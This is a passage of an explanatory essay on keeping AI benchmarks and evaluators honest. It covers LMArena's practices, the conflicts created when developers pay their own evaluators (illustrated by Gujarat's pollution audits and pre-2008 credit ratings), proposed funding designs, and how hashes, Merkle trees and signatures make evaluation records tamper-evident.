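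LMArena sees nothing wrong with gains that come from choosing the version its visitors like best, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That holds if the reader wants the model those visitors prefer, but that model may be no better at a hospital's or a bank's work. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a version chosen to please visitors. In 2025 Meta faced reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version instead of the one it released. Meta denied the reports, though its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

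### Unequal access to the votes

Each contest also gives the developer a question from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the small developer Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. The organisers had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired.

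LMArena objected that open models account for 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the researchers' own figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that many of those models come from the largest developers.

To find out what the data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. They then compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users:

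| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena's objection is fair. A language model judged these answers, so the win rates don't translate directly into Arena points. The table is still good evidence that a developer can get much better at one test's style of question without improving in general. Some questions also repeat, and 7.3% of those Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

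The researchers disclose that Cohere has models on the leaderboard. They stood to gain from finding that larger competitors had an unfair advantage, so their interpretation warrants more caution than their counts.

### What the Arena changed, and who pays it

LMArena promised some changes in its reply and has made others since. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which fall well short of what the researchers wanted:

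| What Singh and colleagues asked for | The current rules |
|---|---|
| No developer can withdraw a score | Developers can withdraw an unreleased model, and only they see its results |
| A public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Equal rates of removal for open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
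| A full list of removed models | A public list of retired models |

Some of the other rules help guard against lucky scores and switched models. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or suppress the score. If a model had private tests before its release, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that launches a model early on the Arena must confirm in writing that it is the same one it will release. These rules were largely in place by 30 April 2026, the date on Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, but readers still don't learn from them how many versions a developer tried. The Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

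The company now earns its money from paid evaluations, and the developers it ranks are among its customers. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. The company launched its first commercial product in September 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. Arena's *$100M in eight months* puts its annualized revenue at more than $100 million. In January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion.

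The Arena would find it hard to sell a rank outright, because visitors cast the votes and the company publishes its ranking software and some of its data. It could more easily favour customers where it has discretion, such as in deciding how many private versions its system can accommodate, though nobody has shown that it does. It could remove most of the doubt by listing beside each score whether the developer is a customer and how many versions the developer has tested.

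### Designs that keep a test honest

A benchmark's owner can keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but the test may still be bad, and the owner can favour a client without anyone noticing. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping the content private, such as the questions and answers, while making the design public, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

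Existing tests differ in how much they disclose. NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret, often even after a test is over, but publishes its procedures and detailed results. It tests all vendors on the same data in the same environment. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, also keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret, but discloses only the broad categories they cover. Readers of SEAL therefore depend much more on the good faith of Scale AI, which has a financial tie to an AI developer because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes everything, so anyone can check it, but any developer can also train on it.

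The split is a good basis for a certificate, except that it would keep the scoring rule private, because Truong and colleagues count the rule as content. Readers would then not know, for instance, whether D's crashes count as misses. A certifier can instead publish the rule and keep only the essays and their labels secret.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret for AI than for a school exam. A student may remember a few questions, but an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it. NIST's approach avoids this problem when the system runs on the evaluator's own machines, but the most advanced developers rarely allow that.

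Regularly replacing the questions limits the damage. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes retiring a fixed share of them in every round and publishing the old ones so that outsiders can look for mistakes. If a certifier replaces a fifth of its essays each time, starting with the oldest, a leaked essay is gone within five rounds. The certifier then needs a constant supply of new essays, and this year's scores may not be comparable with last year's. The replacements also have to be new, unlike the Arena questions that came back in January.

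The same researchers want proctored runs, in which every model runs in the same sealed environment, which logs all inputs and outputs. Testers would publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand so that nobody could swap them later. Proctoring would also prevent a developer from secretly giving its own model more computing power, as long as the rules fix the amount. But developers would have to submit their models for testing, and the researchers' prototype, PeerBench, cannot compel them to.

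Having an outside body run the test is more practical when a developer already owns it. OpenAI could give its test for made-up answers to an independent body, which would run it on several companies' models and publish all the scores without revealing the questions. That body would also apply the same settings to every model, whereas developers often use different ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, OpenAI reported results on 477 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500 for Claude 4. However, the questions in any test that a developer supplies may suit its own models.

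Even a neutral author can skew a test by how it selects questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, for keeping only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. Suppose two systems, D and E, each catch half of a set of difficult essays, but not the same half. If the author keeps only the essays that D missed, D scores 0% and E may well score 100%.

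### Questions to ask of any benchmark

1. Who funded it, and who owns the questions? Ask for the terms of the contract as well as the sponsor's name, because Epoch AI had named OpenAI a month before it explained what OpenAI could see. If a developer owns the test, don't use it to rank that developer against its competitors without a large held-out set.
2. Who has seen the items? Count anyone who has the questions without the answers, and any developer whose servers have already received them in an earlier test. Ask too which systems the author used to select the questions.
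3. Who may withdraw a score? The safest answer is nobody, once testing has begun. If developers can withdraw, the benchmark should at least publish how many did.
4. How many tries were allowed? Ask for the number of versions tested, including unreleased ones, and for all their scores. A single score is enough only if there was a single try.

If the owner won't answer one of these questions, the certifier should choose another benchmark or write "not disclosed" next to the score on the certificate.

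## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Under issuer-pays, a company chooses and pays its own assessor, so a certifier that writes "not disclosed" next to a developer's score may lose that developer as a client. The six companies that signed the White House accord are hiring their auditors this way. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under recent IVO laws and bills too.

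### When leniency pays

Suppose that D's developer gives a certifier $2 million of repeat business and will go elsewhere if D fails. The certifier could pass D anyway. If the truth came out, readers would stop trusting its certificates and it would lose $20 million. Leniency pays when

value of the repeat business > chance of detection × loss if detected

With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the $2 million at stake, so leniency is profitable. With a 15% chance, the expected loss is $3 million and leniency is unprofitable. The break-even point is a 10% chance of detection.

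If a certifier has ten clients worth $2 million each and would lose them all if caught being lenient, it risks $20 million to keep one client. It gains from leniency unless the chance of detection is above 10%, which is one client's share of its income. A certifier with two equal clients gains unless that chance is above 50%, while one with a hundred equal clients has reason to stay honest even at 2%. Before hiring a certifier, a buyer should therefore ask how much of its income comes from its largest client.

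The model does not account for the many certifiers who would refuse to pass a bad product at any price. But a certifier can be lenient without deciding to cheat, for example by accepting a valued client's excuses for failed tests more readily than a new client's.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment on third-party auditors of factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

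From 1996, Gujarat required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors probably skipped some readings.

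The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Fixed pay: a central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Re-checks: engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
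- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

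| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with re-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the first row shows that some auditors were still skewing their readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so choosing more honest firms can't explain the difference.

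The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, since the regulator used its harshest penalties in less than 10% of cases just above the limit but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

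The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers argue that the other parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work.

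In the model's terms, random assignment removed most of the value of repeat business, re-checks raised the chance of detection, and better pay gave auditors more to lose. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over time, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors have any say. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

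### How far Gujarat resembles AI

Certifying products like D is fairly similar to auditing a factory. A test is cheap, and a second laboratory can repeat it on new essays within days. An accreditor could repeat the tests behind one certificate in five and publish how far each certifier's figures were from its own.

Assessing the most advanced models is less like testing waste water, partly because there may be no definite reading to re-check. Two teams can honestly disagree about whether a company's safety controls are adequate, whereas two samples of the same waste water should give nearly the same number. A bonus for agreement would therefore reward a team for guessing what the other will think.

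AI evaluation also involves far fewer organizations than the pollution audits did. In the second year, the researchers had 27 audit firms to spread among 233 plants. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models, and few evaluators can test them. Those evaluators need weeks or months to learn how a company works, whereas a pollution auditor spent about three days a year at each plant.

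Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. The White House accord gives nobody the power to act on a report about an AI model, so even an accurate report may not change much.

Finally, the old system in Gujarat was so bad that all sides thought its reports were unreliable, and almost any serious reform might have improved it. An evaluator that does the work and is only slightly too lenient leaves less room for improvement, so nobody should expect an 80% drop in errors from assigning evaluators to AI companies.

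### Credit ratings before 2008

Issuer-pays also failed with credit rating agencies, which had much more at stake than Gujarat's auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another, a practice known as rating shopping. Kalkar and colleagues describe how securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings, which investors relied on until the housing market collapsed.

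Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. As the model predicts, the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

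Shopping among assessors can mislead readers even when every assessor is honest, because the highest of several fair results tends to be too high by chance. If three laboratories each test D on 225 essays, the highest of their results will on average be about 1.7 points too high. A certificate should therefore state whether the developer sought other assessments of the same system, and give their results.

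The reforms after the financial crisis changed how credit rating agencies were paid more than who chose them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. An agency could keep its fee even if its rating disappointed the bank, but the bank still decided whom to hire next time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted what else agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

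In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, much as Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors to industrial plants in Gujarat. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

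### Five ways to fund evaluators

Proposals for AI differ in who picks the evaluator and where the money comes from. Each leaves somebody with influence:

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer payment with safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | Donors, and the developer through access |
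| Government | Officials | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Politicians who control budgets and jobs |
| Pooled fund | An administrator | Developers together | Large contributors, and whoever appoints the administrator |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers that threaten to leave, and the government |

### Developer payment with safeguards

This design is closest to the White House accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote President Trump as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

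The schedule also helps the companies, because they can choose an auditor before settling the minimum internal standards for their safety controls. Stan reports that those standards must be in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on payment tied to findings is a sensible safeguard, but a developer can still reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. A better contract would run for several years, bar the developer from cancelling it over a finding, and rule out renewal. The evaluator would still have a financial reason to be lenient, because other developers may prefer to hire a lenient evaluator.

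In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can require a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert. The authority can choose the reviewer itself or let the firm choose. A buyer of AI systems could likewise choose the reviewer and make the developer pay, without waiting for a law. A group of universities, for example, could make D's developer pay for a test by a laboratory that the universities pick.

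AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the damage itself, so it loses money even if nobody detects its leniency. This is an advantage over a certifier paid by the developer. But insurers also compete for clients, and a disaster could cost more than an insurer has. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) acknowledge in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the scale of possible harm makes AI harder to insure than cars.

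### Philanthropy

Donations let an evaluator such as METR work without payment from developers. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donations don't remove the conflicts of interest created by donors' stakes in AI companies, and developers still control evaluators' access.

Donations can also make evaluators a political target. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much work on AI safety. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but an evaluator whose donors share one view of AI's dangers will find it harder to convince people who reject that view. It should therefore look for donors who disagree with one another about those dangers.

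### Government

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's business, and a law can give it access, but politicians can pressure it. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. The article doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but it does show that a formally independent evaluator can start answering to another office without any change in the law.

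The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues add that salary caps and funding restrictions can hamper a government body, which matters when it has to compete with developers for the same small group of experts.

Governments can fund testing with fees instead of taxes. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they cannot take their applications to a friendlier American reviewer. Such fees would protect an AI evaluator from budget cuts, though an agency that relies on them may become anxious to please the industry.

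### A pooled fund and its administrator

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. The nonprofit would also rotate evaluators after a set period.

Pooled funding weakens a developer's threat to withdraw. Suppose six developers contribute $30 million each, and one withdraws because it dislikes a report. The fund loses a sixth of its income, but the evaluator who wrote the report may lose nothing. Under issuer-pays, that evaluator would have lost the whole contract. The threat is still serious if one company pays much more than the rest, or if several leave together.

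Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, shows how much independence a voluntary arrangement can provide. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it couldn't take the money back if it disliked a decision. But the board relies on Meta to add money to the trust, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that it can't continue without Meta's goodwill.

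They therefore want a law that compels companies to pay. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. Listed companies and brokers must pay it a fee set by rule, and it can take legal action against those that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the PCAOB's budget. The precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the fee funds the PCAOB rather than audits, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

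Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a fund administrator would also make that choice. The process would run as follows:

1. Evaluators submit a plan and a price for the work.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts checks each bidder's skills, security and staffing. It compares prices only among those that qualify.
3. The developer can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
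4. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection. The evaluator gets no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

The administrator would not need to see the findings, which would make it harder to punish an evaluator for them. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto them. Unlike in Gujarat, pay would not depend on accuracy. An evaluator would lose future work only if the body that licenses evaluators later found its assessment deficient.

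Developers could still lobby the legislators who set the fee, and an evaluator would still depend on a developer's cooperation once the work began. Kalkar and colleagues also place the administrator within the body that licenses evaluators, under separate governance. Anyone who gained control of that body could try to influence both the administrator and the licensing of evaluators.

### The proposed clearinghouse

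The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly, and an opt-in fee on the industry would fund the clearinghouse.

The opt-in fee is the weak point because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that gets a bad result can threaten to leave. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could be closed for not submitting an audit, about 30% of plants submitted none. Some of these had shut down or didn't qualify, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that the rest included especially dirty plants. A voluntary clearinghouse for AI would have less power to stop developers from opting out, unless customers or insurers refused to deal with those outside it.

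The clearinghouse would also control both accreditation and assignments. Splitting these powers between two bodies would be safer, because an auditor that displeased a single body could lose both. But a single body would be quicker to set up and easier for Congress to hold responsible.

### Objections to assigned evaluators

Developers can reasonably object that an outside administrator might assign them an evaluator who doesn't understand their system. Suppose twelve evaluators hold a general licence, but only three can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A random draw among all twelve would pick an unqualified one three times out of four. The administrator can avoid this by drawing only from the three, or by letting several specialists work together under one lead. But with so few candidates, a developer can guess who might get the job and try to win them all over in advance.

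Delay is also a serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months. If bids, committee meetings and objections take that long, the evaluator will not be in place until the next model is released. The administrator can instead appoint an evaluator to a company for two or three years, so that it is already in place when a model is ready. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where assessors need time to learn about a client. Longer assignments need a fixed end because they also give the evaluator and the company time to become friendly.

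Developers could also capture the administrator. Under issuer-pays, a developer has to find a lenient evaluator, but with an administrator, all developers have a single body to influence. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the administrator's governance, publishing its rules and having outsiders audit its accounts every year. These measures would help, but the committee would still have a lot of discretion, because deciding who is best suited to a job takes judgement.

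Gujarat's software removes that discretion, but a random draw could assign an expert on child safety to a cyber evaluation. To combine the two methods, a committee can publish a list of qualified evaluators, with its reasons, and software can then draw one of them. Developers would lobby over who gets on the list, but outsiders could at least see who was left off.

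## Signing a result so that later changes can be detected

Even if the evaluator was chosen fairly, its result can change before readers see it. The developer can publish a better score than the one in the report, and the evaluator can rewrite its scoring rules once it knows the outcome. A signed record lets readers detect many such changes.

Suppose a laboratory with no ties to the industry tests Detector D on 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts. D flags 930 of the machine-written texts and 50 of the human-written ones. The laboratory wants to publish a certificate that anyone can check, but keep the texts secret so that developers can't train on them.

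### Fixing the test in advance

Before it runs D, the laboratory uses hashes to commit to the texts and a scoring plan. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. In an example from falsify, a free tool for recording test plans, lowering a pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80 changes the start of the hash from 9cb2a71b to 77559d46. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

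A plain hash can still give a secret away if someone can guess the contents. D's developer could hash every essay in its own collection and look for matches with the laboratory's list. The laboratory prevents this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each text before hashing it:

commitment = SHA-256(salt, text, label)

The label is "human" or "machine". Without the salt, the developer can't test its guesses. The laboratory can later reveal the salt, text and label, and anyone can recompute the hash. The laboratory can't substitute a different text, because it would have to find one that gives the same hash. Each text needs its own salt, or revealing one text's salt would let the developer test guesses about all the others.

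The scoring plan can be public. It specifies the version of D and the threshold. Under the plan, crashes on machine-written texts count as misses, no exclusions are allowed once the test has begun, and the test ends after 2,000 texts. The laboratory hashes the plan as well. PRML, the format that falsify uses, has fields for the metric, the pass mark, the hash of the test data and the random seed.

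Few published evaluations let readers see the rules for judging the results. Cüneyt Öztürk, the creator of PRML, read the 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks. In only three of them could a reader work out what separated a good result from a bad one, according to his funding appeal on Manifund, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*. Öztürk has an interest in this finding because he is seeking funding for a remedy, but he published his classification of every case so that others could dispute it.

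### Proving that one text was in the set

The laboratory doesn't have to publish 2,000 separate commitments. It can combine them in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single hash, the root, at the top. With four texts, whose commitments are h₁ to h₄, the tree looks like this:

- h₁₂ = SHA-256(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = SHA-256(h₃, h₄)
- root = SHA-256(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The laboratory publishes only the root. Suppose that D's developer later doubts that text 3 was part of the test. The laboratory gives the developer text 3 with its label and salt, plus h₄ and h₁₂. The developer then:

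1. hashes the salt, text and label to get h₃
2. hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄
3. hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the answer with the published root.

If the root recomputed from the parts supplied matches the published one, text 3 was in the set when the laboratory published the root. The other three texts stay secret. For a set of 2,000 texts, the laboratory has to supply only 11 hashes, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. At 32 bytes each, they take up 352 bytes. *Composable Attestation* (2026) describes the same check for AI systems spread over many machines.

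The proof also shows that the laboratory hasn't changed the label, but the label may have been wrong from the start, for example if the laboratory labelled a human text "machine". An outsider can look for such mistakes by choosing 50 texts at random and asking the laboratory to open them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### What goes into the record

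The laboratory now runs D and saves every output: D's score for each text, its verdict, the time and any error message. Vext Labs, a company that sells signed records of AI activity, argues that each item missing from such a file is a place where the number could be wrong without outsiders knowing. The 2,000 outputs form a second Merkle tree. The record then needs these fields:

| Field | Entry for D | What a reader can detect with it |
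|---|---|---|
| System version | D 4.2, with a hash of its files | A certificate used for another version |
| Configuration | Threshold 0.5, default settings | Special settings that customers don't get |
| Test set | Root of the tree of texts | Texts swapped after the test |
| Scoring plan | Hash of the plan, with its timestamp | Rules changed after the test |
| Code | Hash of the scripts that ran D and counted the results | A different way of counting |
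| Outputs | Root of the tree of outputs | Edited outputs |
| Scores | 930 of 1,000 machine texts flagged, 50 of 1,000 human texts flagged | A different number in an advertisement |
| Exclusions | None; 12 crashes on machine texts, counted as misses | Texts dropped without explanation |
| Conflicts declared | $400 of free credits from D's developer | Ties that the laboratory left out |
| Signer | The laboratory's name and public key | A certificate from somebody else |

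If D is an online service, the laboratory never has D's files and can't hash them. It can record only the developer's version name and the test dates, so the first field relies on the developer to report the version accurately.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers had filled in none.

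### Signing the record and checking the signature

Two programs can write the same record in different bytes, which gives the files different hashes. For example, one may write 0.93 and the other 0.930, or one may put the scores before the exclusions and the other after. The laboratory therefore needs a fixed format for the record. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) sets out a suitable rule for hardware benchmarks. Fields go in alphabetical order with no spare spaces, each decimal number takes the shortest form that preserves its exact value, and the file ends with a line break.

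The laboratory hashes these bytes and signs the hash with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Its secret key is a large number, a. Its public key is A = aB, where B is a point on a curve that everyone using the scheme shares. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from A to a. To sign a message M, here the record's hash, the laboratory's software:

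1. produces a secret number r for this message only, and computes R = rB
2. computes k, a hash of R, A and M together
3. computes S = r + ka, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number.

The signature is the pair R and S, which takes up 64 bytes. A reader who has the record, the signature and the public key can compute k and check that

SB = R + kA

This holds for a genuine signature because SB = (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB) = R + kA. If someone changes 930 to 980 in the record, M and k change, and SB no longer equals R + kA. A forger would need the secret key a to sign the changed record.

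The laboratory publishes A on its website, and preferably also in its accreditor's register. A reader should take the key from one of those places, never from the certificate. The reader should also confirm that the certified version of D is the one on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes a similar check for grant applications, matching the evaluated file against the one the applicant submitted.

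### Timestamps and logs

A date in the record is only the laboratory's claim. To support it, the laboratory sends a hash to an independent timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. The laboratory does this for the plan and test set before the run, and again for the finished record. Each timestamp proves that a file existed by the time given.

The laboratory then enters the record in a transparency log, a public list of signed records that anyone can check for deletions and alterations. The open-source signing project Sigstore runs one such log, called Rekor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Rekor is meant to prevent anyone from making a signature and then hiding it. A Chainguard tutorial shows that an entry can consist of the record's hash, the signature and the public key, so the record itself can stay private.

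The log is also a Merkle tree, and readers can check that it has only grown. Suppose it held four entries yesterday and gained two today. Today's root is then

new root = SHA-256(old root, h₅₆)

where h₅₆ is the hash of the two new entries' hashes. A reader who kept yesterday's root asks the log for h₅₆ and does the sum. If the operator had deleted or altered any of the first four entries, the answer wouldn't match. These proofs stay small. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

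These checks work only if someone has kept an earlier root. Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* describes a log that worked correctly, but concludes that "nobody trusts my log server". An auditor who arrived late had no earlier root to compare and had to assume that the operator had been honest from the start. Rekor has outside monitors, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced built-in support for witnesses, outsiders who check that each new root extends the last one. According to Sigstore, the new version no longer timestamps entries, so the laboratory still needs the timestamp authority.

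### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties the record to the laboratory's key and shows that the record has not changed since it was signed, but the laboratory could still have invented all 2,000 outputs. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out, for signed records of AI decisions, that a signature does not prove that the computation behind a statement ran correctly.

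Some vendors promise much more. In *AISI evaluation can be cryptographic, not contractual*, Irons proposes that the UK's AI Security Institute use his product, Mickai, to sign every prompt, answer and score. He argues that the credibility of its evaluations would then depend on arithmetic rather than on trust in the institute. Irons is right that a court or a future government could check more from such a record than from a signed summary, if it could also get the same model and run the prompts again. But it would be repeating only the prompts the institute had chosen, so if the institute had left out a whole category of dangerous requests, every signature would still be valid and every repeated answer might match.

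CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes a more modest benefit. Readers decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust the signer less, because the signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

### Hive Trust's signed benchmarks

In June 2026, Hive, a company that sells AI tools and signed receipts for AI activity, launched a benchmark page called Hive Trust. In the launch text, thehivery's *Hive Trust*, the company promised "Every claim signed. Every benchmark reproducible." Hive compared its own products with published rivals, such as LLMLingua-2, a method for shortening prompts, and signed the results with Ed25519. It gave a "Hive Verified" badge to any of its products that produced a signed receipt, whatever the receipt contained.

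Hive's method also favoured its products. Each product was an ensemble of the rival's method and three or four of Hive's own, and a "quality oracle" picked the best answer to each question. Hive stated that, by construction, the ensemble could not lose to the rival alone. Suppose that the rival and one Hive method are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. An oracle that always knows which answer is right then scores 96%, because at least one of the two methods is right that often. Customers don't have such an oracle, and if the product chooses between the two answers at random, it scores 80% and costs more to run than the rival.

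Hive's *Benchmark Evidence* page had changed a great deal by September. It now warns that a signature doesn't show that a benchmark was fair, reproducible or independently reviewed. Hive withdrew a claim of a 280-fold improvement because it couldn't find the evidence from the run. Other performance figures remain as the publisher's own reports, with the hardware and number of samples marked "unknown". Some records are unsigned, and the page has no approved key for checking the rest. The results of its pre-registered tests were still pending on 5 September. Hive also concedes that including a rival's method doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will choose the best answer.

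Hive deserves credit for publishing the corrections, which many vendors would not have done, and the missing evidence doesn't show that its products are bad. But checking a signature in June would not have revealed any of these problems. Hive's *Trust* page calls the company "neutral by charter", but that claim is about how it routes customers' requests. It doesn't make Hive a neutral judge of products it sells.

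### How signed records fail

In the June version of its page, Hive told readers to check each signature against the public key in the record itself. D's developer can easily defeat this check by taking a certificate that gives D 88%, changing the figure to 93%, replacing the laboratory's signature with one made using a new key, and putting that key in the record. The new signature is valid, and only a reader who has the laboratory's real key from another source will notice that the laboratory didn't make it. Hive acknowledges this limit in a later version of the page. A developer can also remove the signature and post the number alone, which will deceive any reader who doesn't expect a signature. A public list of the laboratory's certificates makes both kinds of tampering easy to detect.

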